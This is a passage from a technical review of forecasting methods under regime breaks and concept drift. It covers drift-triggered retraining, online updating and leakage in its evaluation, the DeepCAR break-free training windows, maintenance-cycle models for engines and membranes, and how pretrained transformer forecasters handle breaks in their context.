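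This took 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than the monthly schedule. The MASE was lower than with monthly retraining on seven series, the same on one and higher on eight, and 0.8% higher on average. Most of the increase came from Machine 3, where the error rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. Without that machine, the average error was 0.9% lower than with monthly retraining.

Machine 3 differed from the others because its changes were frequent and short. After an alarm, FEDD stops checking for changes until it has collected enough data for a new reference window. On the processor series, it raised no alarm between about hours 2,000 and 3,000, roughly six weeks, although the data changed markedly. The one retraining near hour 2,000 also came too early to help much, because a week of new data would have made up only about 8% of the training history. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues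 suggest keeping monthly retraining for series like these and using the detector for the rest.

The choice mattered little for many of the other series. A model that was never retrained had a fairly steady error on most of them, although its error on memory use rose gradually for five of the eight machines.

### Which data to refit on

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to choose a forecaster's training data after an alarm, using simulations of a radio link. The predictor, a statistical model, forecasts a limit that interference in the next time slot should stay below 99% of the time. It sorts the current interference into one of 15 bins, then estimates the limit from past readings that followed a reading in the same bin.

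In one scenario, the number of interfering transmitters jumps from five to ten. A CUSUM-type detector raises an alarm and estimates when the change began. The table shows the share of readings that stayed below the limit once the predictor had settled after the change.

| Data used for refitting | Coverage (target 0.99) |
|---|---|
| None, the predictor keeps its original fit | 0.746 |
| Passive window: the last 300 readings, whatever the detector reports | 0.930 |
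| Hard-trimmed window: from the estimated change to the alarm, then frozen | 0.873 |
| Anchored window: from the estimated change to now, up to 2,000 readings | 0.975 |
| All data, in the original bins | 0.985 |
| Up to 1,000 recent readings per bin, with old data sorted into new bins | 0.986 |

The hard-trimmed window did worse than the passive window, even though it contains almost no old data. At the alarm, the median number of readings since the estimated change was 270, or about 18 per bin, but estimating a 99% limit directly from past readings takes at least 100. The hard-trimmed window stays that size, while the anchored window grows to about 133 readings per bin. But even the anchored window's coverage fell to 0.87 just after the change, compared with 0.96 for the two methods that kept old data.

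With all the data kept in the original bins, the predictor achieved nearly the same coverage as with bins redrawn from post-change data. However, it used 27% more of the radio channel than a perfect forecast would have, against 20% with the new bins. After the jump, most readings fell into the top few original bins, so the predictor could no longer tell moderate interference from severe. Redrawing the bins restored the resolution, and the old readings still helped to estimate the rare high values.

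A 99% limit depends on rare values, so old data are probably more useful here than they would be for forecasting an average. Mahmood and colleagues did not test neural forecasters, for which window normalisation also helps keep old data usable after a shift.

### Updating after every reading

Online learning updates the network without waiting for scheduled retraining or a drift alarm. In its simplest form, the network takes one gradient descent step on the newest training window each time a reading arrives. In a Salesforce blog post, Liu, Pham and colleagues explain that deep networks learn slowly this way because they can't use large batches or go over the data several times.

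*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet to help forecasters adapt faster as new data arrives. The slow part is a convolutional network that learns by ordinary gradient descent. The fast part is a small adapter in each layer, which uses the layer's recent gradients to adjust the layer's weights immediately. An associative memory stores past adjustments so the network can reuse them when a pattern returns.

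OneNet (2023) runs two forecasters side by side. One relies on each variable's own past and the other on the relationships between variables, and OneNet gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate. A standard rule for such weights is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}$$

where ℓ_i is the latest error of forecaster i and η sets the speed of adjustment. This rule has a lag of its own. Suppose η is 0.1 and one forecaster's error is lower by 0.5 at each of 100 steps. Starting from equal weights, the other forecaster's weight falls to 0.7%. If a break then reverses the advantage, the two need another 100 steps to become equal again. OneNet therefore adds a short-term correction to the weights, which it learns by reinforcement learning.

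### Training on values from the forecast period

The early tests of FSNet and OneNet updated the models on targets from the period they were about to forecast. *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that all the methods it tested did worse when the true values arrived only after the forecast horizon had passed. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, explained the problem in detail and proposed a corrected test.

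Suppose the horizon is 24 hours and the current time is hour 100. Under the old procedure, the model reads an input window that ends at hour 77 and forecasts hours 78 to 101. Only hour 101 is still unknown. Once it is observed, the researchers score the forecast and train the model on hours 78 to 101. The next forecast covers hours 79 to 102, so the model has already trained on 23 of the 24 values used to score it.

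Under the corrected procedure, the model at hour 100 uses all data up to hour 100 to forecast hours 101 to 124, and the whole forecast can't be scored until hour 124. At hour 100, the newest window with a complete horizon has targets from hours 77 to 100, and its input ends at hour 76. If the horizon is one step, the two procedures are the same.

Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared two ways of updating the same models. "Leaked" updates use targets from the forecast period, while "delayed" updates wait until that period ends. The table gives mean squared errors for 24-step forecasts.

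| Dataset | FSNet, leaked | FSNet, delayed | OneNet, leaked | OneNet, delayed | PatchTST, leaked | PatchTST, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.687 | 3.079 | 0.532 | 2.965 | 1.664 | 2.092 |
| ETTm1 | 0.584 | 0.763 | 0.173 | 1.335 | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Weather | 0.786 | 0.875 | 0.379 | 0.861 | 0.546 | 0.735 |
| Electricity use | 5.668 | 6.143 | 2.074 | 9.757 | 4.085 | 4.143 |
| Road traffic | 0.362 | 0.458 | 0.364 | 0.462 | 0.358 | 0.376 |

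With leaked updates, OneNet was best on every dataset except traffic. With delayed updates, PatchTST was best on all five, although its only mechanism for online learning was the plain gradient step. Zhao and Shen put the average increase in error at 107%, but the increases they list for horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps average 180%. By model, the averages are 52% for PatchTST, 111% for FSNet and 378% for OneNet. Zhao and Shen suggest that OneNet's many parameters make it prone to overfitting the newest window.

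They interpret the gap as a sign that the data change substantially within one horizon. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a gradient step on 23 of the 24 scored values also fits the random noise in those values, so leaked updates would look better even on a stationary series.

The delay matters most after a break. Suppose the input window is 96 hours, the horizon is 24 hours, and a new regime starts at hour 101. Each training window covers 120 hours, so the newest complete one mixes old and new data from hour 101 to hour 219. It lies entirely in the new regime from hour 220. The forecaster's input window contains only new data from hour 196, a day before the network can train on an example with no old data.

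If the break is a filter replacement, the first 24 of these updates make the network's forecasts worse. The horizon of each one includes the drop, so training on it pushes the network towards forecasting another drop.

### Adapting before the horizon is complete

Later methods are designed to use the information that arrives during the delay. DSOF, by Lau and colleagues, adds a small "student" network that corrects the forecasts of a larger "teacher", and updates the networks in two ways.

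The slow update waits for complete horizons. It stores recent windows in a buffer and trains both networks on a random batch of them at each step. The fast update trains only the student, as soon as a single new reading x_i arrives. It fills in the rest of the horizon with the teacher's own forecasts:

$$\tilde X = [\,x_i,\; \hat x_{i+1},\; \dots,\; \hat x_{i+H-1}\,]$$

The loss multiplies the weight by γ at each further step, because the filled-in values become less reliable. With γ = 0.9 and a 24-step horizon, the one real reading carries 11% of the total weight, compared with 4% if all steps counted equally.

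The slow update produced most of the gain. On electricity use data, with a simple linear network as the teacher and a 48-step horizon, the squared error was 26.8 without any updates. The fast update alone raised it to 30.7, the slow update alone lowered it to 6.4, and the two together gave 6.2. In an example from ETTh2, the fast update adapted sooner after a sudden change, but its forecasts varied a lot between runs when the series followed a regular cycle.

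*Act Now* (2024) also combines partial and filled-in targets with complete ones from earlier. TAFAS (2025) uses test-time adaptation, which changes a few added parameters while the forecaster is in use. It freezes the trained network and puts small calibration layers before and after it. It trains these layers on the part of the horizon already observed, and again when the horizon is complete. A stretch of bad data can't damage the original network, but the small layers limit how much the method can learn about a new regime.

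Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, doesn't wait for any targets. One small network summarises the latest complete training window as a vector c_{t−H}, and another summarises the current input window as c_t. The difference between them describes how the data have changed, and a third network turns it into two vectors, α and β, that rescale each weight matrix θ:

$$\hat\theta_t = (\alpha^\top \beta) \odot \theta_{t-H}$$

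PROCEED makes one forecast with the rescaled weights and then restores the old ones, so a break can influence the weights as soon as it enters the input window. It learns how to adjust the weights when the data change by training on windows from different times in shuffled order, which exposes it to many artificial shifts. It should work best if the real break resembles one of those shifts. In tests, it lowered error by an average of 21.9% compared with models that were never updated, and by 10.9% compared with other online methods.

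A single summary vector can hide changes that cancel out. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each window by its shares of several learned components and compares the windows component by component. The shares always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and a plain average would lose them. The method therefore gives more weight to the components whose response changed most. In a test without leakage, it had a lower squared error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and horizon.

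### When a fixed model does better

In Zhao and Shen's corrected tests, plain gradient updates did worse than a fixed model in only 3 of 45 combinations. All three used a convolutional network on ETTh2, and the updated model was 2% to 6% worse. OneNet was less reliable. When it combined PatchTST with an FSNet, it did worse than a fixed PatchTST in 5 of 15 cases.

Lau and colleagues found more failures with delayed gradient updates, which did worse than the fixed model in 6 of 27 cases. The linear network DLinear shows how much the horizon matters:

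| DLinear on ETTh2 | 1 step | 24 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after training | 0.470 | 2.269 | 3.389 |
| Delayed gradient updates | 0.386 | 3.038 | 6.251 |
| DSOF | 0.365 | 1.701 | 3.082 |

Updating improved forecasts when the true value arrived one step later but worsened them when it took a day or two. Noise is also a risk because each update relies on a single window. In one-step forecasts of road traffic, the updates became unstable and DLinear's squared error grew to about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.302 for the fixed model.

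Training on batches from a buffer removed most of these failures. DSOF did worse than the fixed model in 6 of 126 cases. Three of these were iTransformer forecasts of electricity use, with errors 22% to 25% higher. Lau and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for ordinary training may not suit online updates.

These tests probably make updating look better than it would in practice. The models trained on the first 20% of each dataset and forecast the last 75%. For ETTh2, that is about four months of training and 15 months of forecasting. On road traffic, Lau and colleagues show that a fixed model does about as well as the updated one early in the test but falls behind later. The main comparisons don't include a model retrained every month on the full history, as ING already does.

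Mahmood and colleagues (2026) simulated a different kind of predictor. When nothing changed, refitting on the last 300 readings gave a coverage of 0.951, against 0.965 without refitting, although its average loss was slightly lower. When the number of transmitters fell from ten to five, refitting did worse on both measures, with a coverage of 0.958 against 0.991 and a loss of 0.057 against 0.039. The fixed predictor had become too cautious, so it used 43% more capacity than a perfect forecast would have, against 34% with refitting, but it kept the interference below the limit. Both results are consistent with the problem with short windows, since 300 readings are too few for a 99% limit.

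Updating can also discard what a model learned about a regime that later returns. In another simulation, the interference tripled and then went back to its original level. After it went back, the predictor with redrawn bins used 39% more of the channel than a perfect forecast, while the one that kept its original bins and all its data used 28% more, with slightly higher coverage. DSOF's buffer has a similar weakness because it keeps only the most recent windows. Lau and colleagues found little benefit from keeping more than about 300 windows, but with hourly data 300 windows cover less than two weeks, so the buffer would contain nothing from last year's holidays.

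Updating a single model takes little computing time. On one graphics card, a plain update took 4.6 milliseconds on ETTh2, which has seven variables, and a DSOF update took 12. With 862 road sensors, the two updates took 11 and 64 milliseconds, which is negligible if readings arrive hourly. But if every series has its own model, updating a million models one after another at 12 milliseconds each would take over three hours.

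Human review can limit how often a forecaster is updated. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues ruled out retraining immediately after an alarm because a data scientist has to check each new model before the bank uses it. Updating a forecaster after every reading would leave no time for that check.

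## Maintenance resets and break-free training windows, from 2023

Retraining and online updating help a forecaster learn a regime it has never seen. After a filter change there is usually little new to learn, because the pollution reading climbs much as it did after earlier changes. The difficulty comes from windows that mix the end of one filter's life with the start of the next. Jungbluth and Lederer (2023) exclude these windows from training with a method called DeepCAR. Other researchers give the forecaster the reset dates or model the whole cycle of wear and servicing.

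### What sets a reset apart

Operators can often find the date of a reset in the maintenance log. PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025), a competition in predicting aircraft engine maintenance, supplied running counts of each engine's washes and workshop visits alongside its sensor readings.

When there is no maintenance log, maintenance dates can be inferred from jumps in the data. Solar panels, for example, lose output as dust builds up and regain it when cleaned. *AI-Powered Dynamic Fault Detection and Performance Assessment in Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) marks a cleaning wherever performance rises between neighbouring readings by more than the upper quartile of the changes plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, then fits a slope to each stretch between cleanings. With daily readings and normally distributed noise, this rule would also mark one to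 three ordinary days a year as cleanings.

Because maintenance resets recur, a model can learn from many complete cycles. The review *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* describes a reverse-osmosis plant, which purifies water by pressing it through membranes. In six years the plant had 190 runs, each lasting from one cleaning to the next.

The toy filter series returns exactly to 20 after its reset, but real servicing often restores only part of the loss. Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, simulated more than 500 engine histories in which each service removes 60% to 80% of the accumulated wear. If the share is always 70% and the engine adds wear d between services, wear is 0.3d after the first service and 0.39d after the second, and levels off at about 0.43d, so later cycles start from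 nearly the same level. By contrast, Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, found that in the simulated engines of the PHM competition, each major service restored less than the one before. A forecaster for such an engine needs the number of past services as well as the date of the last one.

The next maintenance date may already be scheduled, but often the operator uses a forecast to choose it. *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026) cites an estimate that better-timed cleaning would cut the cost of dirt at Chinese solar plants by 36.5% to 50.3%. To time a cleaning, an operator needs to forecast the readings without intervention, and training on windows without resets is a direct way to do that.

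### How DeepCAR chooses its windows

DeepCAR first needs a list of break dates c_0, …, c_{k−1}. They can come from a log or from any detector, and Jungbluth and Lederer tried both, with moving sums (MOSUM) as the detector. The method then caps the window length at half the shortest gap between two breaks, rounded up:

$$s_{\max} = \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\, \min_{i \neq j} |c_i - c_j| \right\rceil$$

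The modeller picks a window length s no greater than s_max. For each training example, the method draws a random start i and checks whether any break lies between i and i + s − 1. If one does, it redraws i until the window contains no break. The rest of DeepAR's training stays the same. The paper calls s the "batch size", a term that normally means the number of windows in one training step.

The shortest gap between the shredder's filter replacements is 380 hours, so the cap on the window length s is half that, 190 hours. Jungbluth and Lederer used 30 hours. A cycle of g hours between replacements contains about g − s windows that do not cross a replacement, so at the cap the shortest cycles provide about 190 windows each. A window longer than 380 hours would not fit inside these cycles.

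The cap can be restrictive. The 192-hour windows that Salinas and colleagues used for electricity would be too long for the shredder. The cap also depends on a single gap, so if a detector reports a false break 40 hours from a real one, the cap falls to 20 hours.

DeepCAR also gives less weight to readings near a break. With 30-hour windows, a reading in the middle of a cycle can appear in 30 break-free windows. The tenth reading after a break can appear in only ten, and the first in only one.

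### The experiments

Jungbluth and Lederer tested the method on four series:

- the shredder's hourly filter readings, with ten further measurements such as temperatures and pressures as inputs
- a German football team's goal difference, which restarts each season
- the daily one-year US Treasury rate, with recessions as the breaks
- a simulated series of 3,000 values with 13 breaks

The DeepAR network was very small, with four LSTM units followed by a three-unit layer, and it was not tuned. The filter data were split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The same window rule, called BatchCP when used with other models, was also applied to a Transformer. The table gives the RMSE on the test data, and the naive baseline is a forecast that repeats the last value.

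| Series and model | Windows containing a break | Naive | All windows | Clean windows, hand-picked breaks | Clean windows, MOSUM breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, DeepAR | 2.7% | 382.08 | 147.83 | 112.67 | 117.75 |
| Filter, Transformer | – | 382.08 | 96.23 | 91.02 | 93.12 |
| Football, DeepAR | about a third | 51.78 | 25.62 | 14.89 | 18.63 |
| Treasury rate, DeepAR | about 2.7% | 8.17 | 5.93 | 5.37 | 5.61 |
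| Simulated, DeepAR | 22% | 9.33 | 5.77 | 5.40 | 5.62 |

With hand-picked breaks, the error fell by 24% on the filter series, 42% on football, 9% on the Treasury rate and 6% on the simulated series. The Transformer's error fell by 5%. (The paper's text gives DeepAR's football error as 51.78, but the 42% matches the 25.62 in its table.)

In all five comparisons, training on clean windows beat training on all windows, and hand-picked dates beat detected ones. If the three versions were equally good, that exact order would appear in all five about once in 7,800 attempts. Two of the comparisons use the same series, so they are not fully independent, but the direction of the effect is fairly credible.

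The size of the effect is much less certain, because the paper reports a single run for each setting and the results of a network this small can vary considerably with its random starting weights. On the filter data, switching to a Transformer without any treatment of breaks lowered the error by 35%, more than clean windows did for DeepAR.

The gains also don't increase with the share of windows that contain a break. On the filter series, the rule excluded 30 starting points for each of nine breaks, or 270 out of about 10,170, and the error fell by 24%. On the simulated series, where the break dates are certain, it excluded eight times that share, but the error fell by only 6%.

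The reset derivation for DeepAR gives another check. In that derivation, resets lower the one-step forecast by the chance of a reset times the size of the drop. To raise the RMSE from 112.67 to 147.83, resets would have to add an error of about 96 millibar. The first 60% of the record contains seven replacements in 6,120 hours, so the drop would have to exceed 80,000 millibar. That is implausible, since the naive forecast's error is only 382. The network may have learned to expect drops mainly at high readings, where technicians tend to replace filters, which would make the error larger there. If it did not, most of the gain has some other cause, such as chance.

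If the split is chronological, the test period contains no listed filter replacement, because it starts at hour 8,160 and the last listed replacement was at hour 7,100. Without a listed break, the test can't show how DeepCAR forecasts just after a reset. No replacement is listed for the last 3,100 hours, although the longest earlier gap was 1,270 hours, so either the list is incomplete or one filter stayed in place more than twice as long as any other. If a filter did stay in place that long, the test readings probably rose well above those in training, and the test would mainly measure how well each network extrapolates. Every method had a larger error on the test data than in training, which is consistent with this.

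The Treasury errors are hard to interpret. The recession dates suggest that the series starts in the early 1960s, so its last fifth would begin around 2011. The one-year rate stayed below 5% from then until the end of 2022. If the errors are in percentage points, a forecast of zero every day would have had an RMSE below 5, better than any method in the table. The calculation of the cap on window length also contains an error. It uses a gap of 1,389 days, which gives a cap of 695, but two of the listed breaks are only 561 days apart, which gives 281. The error didn't affect the results because the windows were 50 days long, but the cap would have allowed 600-day windows, which would have skipped that regime.

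MOSUM missed some of the filter replacements. Jungbluth and Lederer set its bandwidth to 0.2, and in the software package they cite, values below 0.5 are fractions of the series length. The bandwidth would then be 2,040 hours, longer than any gap between listed replacements, so each moving sum would cover more than one cycle. MOSUM might have detected more replacements with a shorter bandwidth.

The recycling company uses the method every day, according to Jungbluth and Lederer's *DeepCAR*. Outsiders can't easily repeat the filter experiment because the paper's code repository describes notebooks only for the football data. Jungbluth and Lederer write that they know of no earlier deep-learning forecaster that accounts for change points. Two years earlier, Wood, Roberts and Zohren's trading system had given change-point scores to an LSTM, although it did not output forecasts.

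### The hours after a reset

Removing windows that straddle a reset prevents the network from learning false drops, but it also removes every example of the inputs that the forecaster receives just after a reset. In the toy filter series, DeepCAR would train only on windows that climb steadily. One hour after the replacement, its input would be 30, 32, 20, although none of its training windows contained a drop.

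The paper doesn't give the split of the 30 hours between input and horizon. With 24 hours of input, the forecaster's input would include values from both sides of the break for 23 hours after each replacement. Nine replacements make 207 such hours, or 2% of the record. If errors in those hours were five times as large as usual, the overall RMSE would rise by 22%, which would cancel about 70% of DeepCAR's gain on the filter data. A DeepAR network trained on all windows would also make errors in those hours, but its training would have included some windows that contain a break. Jungbluth and Lederer count 265 occasions on which DeepAR's training included a change point.

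Given the date of the reset, a forecaster can drop the readings from before it. The network must then also train on short inputs, or the shortened input will be as unlike its training data as a window that spans the reset. DeepAR's zero-padded windows already allow short inputs, so a modeller could treat each filter's life as a separate series. The hours after a replacement would become ordinary training examples, and DeepAR's input for the age of the series would give the time since the last replacement. The cap on window length would be unnecessary, because a window could be longer than the cycle it covers.

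The average in DeepAR's scale would need to cover only the real readings. If it includes 23 zeros and one real reading of 20, the scale is 1.83 and the reading enters the network as 10.9 instead of about 0.95. Jungbluth and Lederer did not compare DeepCAR with such a method, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

### Time since the last reset and the date of the next

The time since the last reset can be a useful input even when the input window contains no break. In the toy series, the reading is 18 plus twice the number of hours since the filter change, counting the first hour as 1. A network that receives the number of hours can forecast well from a single reading.

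Real cycles are less regular, but the time since the last cleaning is still a useful input because their stages differ. In the reverse-osmosis plant, particle deposits came first, followed by growing biofilm and mineral scale. Chlorine, electrical conductance and dissolved solids were the best predictors of fouling early in a run, while turbidity, nitrate and organic nitrogen mattered more later. Without the time since cleaning, a forecaster would have to infer the stage from the readings.

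The same input can let the forecaster account for a planned reset. Suppose the forecast starts after the sixth reading of the toy series, and the operators have booked a filter change just before the eighth. For the next two readings, the hours since the last change will be 7 and 1, so the forecasts are 32 and 20. Without the booking as input, a forecaster that continues the climb would predict 32 and 34.

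The training data should contain the maintenance bookings as they stood when each forecast was due. A log records when the work actually happened, which the forecaster could not have known in advance. A network trained on the log learns to treat the date as certain, so when a booked change slips by a day, for 24 hours its forecast is too low by the full size of the drop. Training on the original bookings would teach the network how often they slip.

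The forecaster can take planned events as ordinary inputs, or it can remove their effects from the history and add them back in the forecast. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, developed the second approach for events such as holidays and promotions. Their method, Loki, writes each value as an underlying value multiplied by an event effect:

$$Y_t = Y_t^0\, e^{S_t}$$

If S is 0.2 on a holiday, the value is 22% higher than it would otherwise be. One small model uses the event calendar to estimate S for every step in the input window and the horizon. Loki divides the input by the estimated effects, forecasts the underlying values, and multiplies the forecast by the effects of the scheduled events.

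On five datasets covering ride-hailing, taxi traffic, two kinds of retail sales and bike rentals, Loki's mean absolute error was 2.2% to 11.7% lower than that of the best of 18 other methods. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave the same event information directly to the forecaster as an input, the error was higher on all five datasets. This suggests that separating out the events' effect works better than having the network learn it.

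Loki can't handle a filter replacement as it stands, because it assumes that the effects of an event fade, and the readings after a filter change never return to their old path. The approach can be adapted by treating the effect as a lasting step. In the toy series, the first reading after the replacement was 20 but would have been 34 with the old filter, so the step is 14. Subtracting 14 from the old readings turns the input 30, 32, 20 into 16, 18, 20, and a network trained only on steady climbs would then correctly forecast 22 and 24. With noisy readings, the size of the step is uncertain for the first few hours, but its typical size at earlier resets is a good starting estimate.

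A planned service can also change several things at once, such as the filter, the pump speed and the oil temperature. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasters can use advance knowledge of such changes on 37,665 tasks, in which future events set one or more inputs to chosen values. When those values had not occurred in the history, the forecasters' advantage over a naive method shrank as the events set more inputs together. A repeat of an earlier service should therefore be easier to forecast than a service that combines several new settings.

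### Modelling the maintenance cycle

Operators often care more about when the next service is due than about the readings. In the PHM competition, teams predicted how many flights each engine had left before a compressor wash (typically due within about 1,250 flights), a turbine overhaul (within 6,000) and a compressor overhaul (within 12,500). The forecast target is then the time of the next reset, and earlier resets show how long a cycle lasts.

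Inoue, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Remaining Cycle Estimation based on a Maintenance Cycle Model*, gave each engine one health value for each kind of service. The value declines with use and returns to its starting level at the service. Each observed feature is a weighted sum of the remaining flights x_j:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j + c_i$$

Suppose one feature weights the flights left before two overhauls by 0.8 and 0.2, a second weights them by 0.1 and 0.9, and both constants are zero. If the engine has 500 flights left before the first overhaul and 200 before the second, the features are 440 and 230. Solving the two equations recovers 500 and 200. In this model a reset is no longer a break, because it only returns one x_j to its highest value. The two features Inoue and colleagues used were the compressor's efficiency and the relative rise in temperature between the compressor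 outlet and the turbine outlet. To reduce noise, they found the sudden jumps in each feature and fitted a straight line between each pair of jumps.

Han and Liang (2025), in *Estimating Cycles to Maintenance Events For Jet Engines Using Engine-specific Measurement Residual*, also used linear models. They first fitted a linear regression for each engine to remove the effects of altitude, speed and other flight conditions, which made services visible as sudden jumps. Each jump can also be used to calibrate the forecast, because the number of flights left before service is zero at that point. For washes, they assumed that the turbine temperature signal rises at a constant rate, about 2.9 units per 100 flights, and that the next wash comes after a fixed total rise.

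Pankaj and colleagues used LSTMs to predict washes and compressor overhauls. They noticed that each wash partly restored a measure of the compressor's health, so they added an input that is 1 wherever such a recovery appears and 0 elsewhere. They report that the network did well with this input and a loss function adapted to the competition, but not how it did without the input.

The competition scored the teams first on a test set and then on a final validation set. The table combines the test scores from Han and Liang's paper with the final scores from the PHM Society's *PHM 2025 Data Challenge Ongoing Leader Board* (2025). Lower scores are better.

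| Team | Method | Test score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pankaj and colleagues | LSTMs with a recovery input, plus other networks | 0.35 | 97.69 |
| Han and Liang | Straight lines calibrated at each service | 21.17 | 128.7 |
| Inoue and colleagues | Health values that reset at each service | 36.28 | 48.56 |

Inoue and colleagues rose from sixth in the test phase to second in the final, just behind the winner's 47.54. Pankaj and colleagues won the test phase but finished twelfth in the final. Part of their test score came from steps that would not be available in service. They adjusted some predictions by hand and reconstructed the order of the shuffled test files, which they describe as a key factor in their ranking. An airline could not do this reconstruction when making a forecast because it would have no later files to compare.

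Han and Liang's model was also simple and fell just as badly, so the results don't show that simple cycle models are more robust than neural networks. The training, test and validation sets had only four engines each, and Han and Liang count 47 scored samples, so a few large errors could determine the ranking.

Inoue and colleagues also improved their results by adjusting their forecasts to the scoring rule, which penalises a late prediction twice as heavily as an equally early one. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the best forecast under that penalty is about 0.28 standard deviations earlier than the mean. The rule also gives errors more weight when a service is close, which moves the best forecast earlier still. In cross-validation on the training engines, the adjustment cut their average score from 47.36 to 24.22 and their worst from 282.31 to 75.38. A missed overhaul also costs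 more than an early one in practice, so a maintenance forecast needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

Leyli-Abadi and colleagues studied a related problem, estimating an engine's current health from seven noisy sensors. Averaged over ten health measures, a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new reading, had the lowest RMSE, at 0.00085. A GRU had 0.00095, and a feed-forward network that used only the current readings had 0.00116. But the Kalman filter drifted over time and had difficulty around maintenance. It assumed that health changes between steps only by random amounts, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A service that reverses 70% of a 0.03 loss raises health by 0.021, about 66 times that standard deviation. If the service date is logged, the modeller could allow for a much larger change at that step, so the filter would immediately give the new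 readings much more weight. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues did not test this.

Membrane studies have tested forecasts and their stated uncertainty over many more cycles. *Predictive Maintenance for Ultrafiltration Membranes Using Explainable Similarity-Based Prognostics* (2026) predicted how many filtration cycles a membrane had left before its end of life. Over 2,668 test cycles, the average error was 4.08 cycles, or about eight minutes, which is accurate enough to give operators the 20 to 30 cycles of warning they need to prepare a chemical cleaning. However, the prediction intervals were too narrow. Those meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 68.6%, and only 64.8% when the membrane had 6 to 15 cycles left, the range that matters most for scheduling.

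## Pretrained forecasters and breaks in their context, 2024 to 2026

Most of the corrections so far require training or updating a model on the series being forecast. In 2024, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM showed that one large network, trained once on many series, can forecast series it never trained on. The user gives such a pretrained forecaster a series' recent history, called the context, and gets a forecast with no further training. The network's weights stay fixed, so the forecast can recover from a break only if the part of the context from before the break loses influence. Either the network reduces that influence in its own calculations, or the user shortens the context or adds information about the break.

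### How fixed weights can discount old readings

TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is a transformer with about 330 million parameters, according to *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026). The smaller t0-alpha has 102 million, and *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in detail. Both models cut the context into patches of 32 readings. In each layer, attention scores every patch and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A patch that scores s higher than another gets eˢ times its weight.

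A long context makes this harder. Suppose the context has 8,192 readings, the most that t0-alpha reads, and a break falls just before the last patch. The other 255 patches come from the old regime, and with equal scores they get 99.6% of the weight. The newest patch must score about 10 higher than each of them to cut their share to 1%. In a context of eight patches, scoring 6.5 higher is enough. In t0-alpha, scores also decrease with distance, which gives recent patches more weight whether or not a break has happened, much as exponential weighting does.

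A break rarely falls exactly between two patches, so one patch usually contains readings from before and after it. Attention can only weight that patch as a whole, so the rest of the network has to separate the old readings from the new.

### A transformer that averages over break dates

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, asked whether a transformer with fixed weights can, in principle, handle a break in the best possible way. They used a regression whose coefficients change once, at an unknown date:

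$$y_i = w_1 \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i \;\; (i \le n^*), \qquad y_i = w_2 \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i \;\; (i > n^*)$$

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error averages over all possible break dates k:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t)$$

Here m_k(t) is the prediction from a regression on only the data after date k, and α_k(t) is the probability, given the data so far, that the break came at k. Bayesian online detection averages over run lengths in the same way.

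Dudley and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes this average. An attention head with equal weights takes a running average of the data, and the next layer multiplies it by the position number to get a running total. At the forecast position, a separate head for each candidate date retrieves the total up to that date, and the network subtracts it from the latest total. This gives the total since that date, which is all the regression needs. The last layers compute a prediction and a probability for each candidate date, then combine them.

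The first nine readings of the toy filter series show how the subtraction works for a simple average. They total 224, and the first seven total 182. If the break came after the seventh reading, the two readings in the new regime total 42 and average 21. If it came after the sixth, the three readings in the new regime total 74 and average 24.7.

According to the theorem, some transformer approximates the optimal average to any desired accuracy when the data are bounded. The number of attention heads in the construction grows with the number of candidate break dates. For the last forecast in a sequence of 30, the construction needs 29 heads if nothing is known about the break date, 11 if the date must lie between 10 and 20, and one if the exact date is an input.

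The proof sketch wrongly computes the probability of each candidate break date from only the data after that date. It omits the terms for earlier data as if they cancelled, but they don't, because each candidate date assigns a different set of readings to the old regime. The error is easy to fix because the construction already retrieves the totals up to each date.

A more important limit is that the construction gives a sufficient network size, not a necessary one. TimesFM-3 has only 16 heads per layer, but the theorem does not rule out that it handles thousands of candidate dates in some other way. The theory also covers only one break and linear relationships, treats each reading separately although real models use patches, and does not show that training would find the right weights.

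### Four levels of information about the date

To see what transformers learn in practice, Dudley and colleagues trained small ones on sequences of 30 data points, with the break at a random position from 10 to 20. They then tested the networks on 5,000 sequences, all with the break after the twelfth point. Four versions of the network received different information about when the break occurred.

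| Information about the date | Just before the break | First forecast after the break | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date, in advance | Lowest error | About the error of a forecast with no data | Improve with each new point |
| Exact date, after the break | Higher error | Much larger error | Match the first version at once |
| Range of possible dates | Higher error | Much larger error | Need several points to recover |
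| None | Higher error | Much larger error | Need several points to recover |

The last two versions performed alike because every training sequence had its break in the same range, so the network could learn the range without being given it. Knowing the exact date also helped before the break, because that version could rely fully on the old regime until the twelfth point, while the others had to allow for a break that might already have happened.

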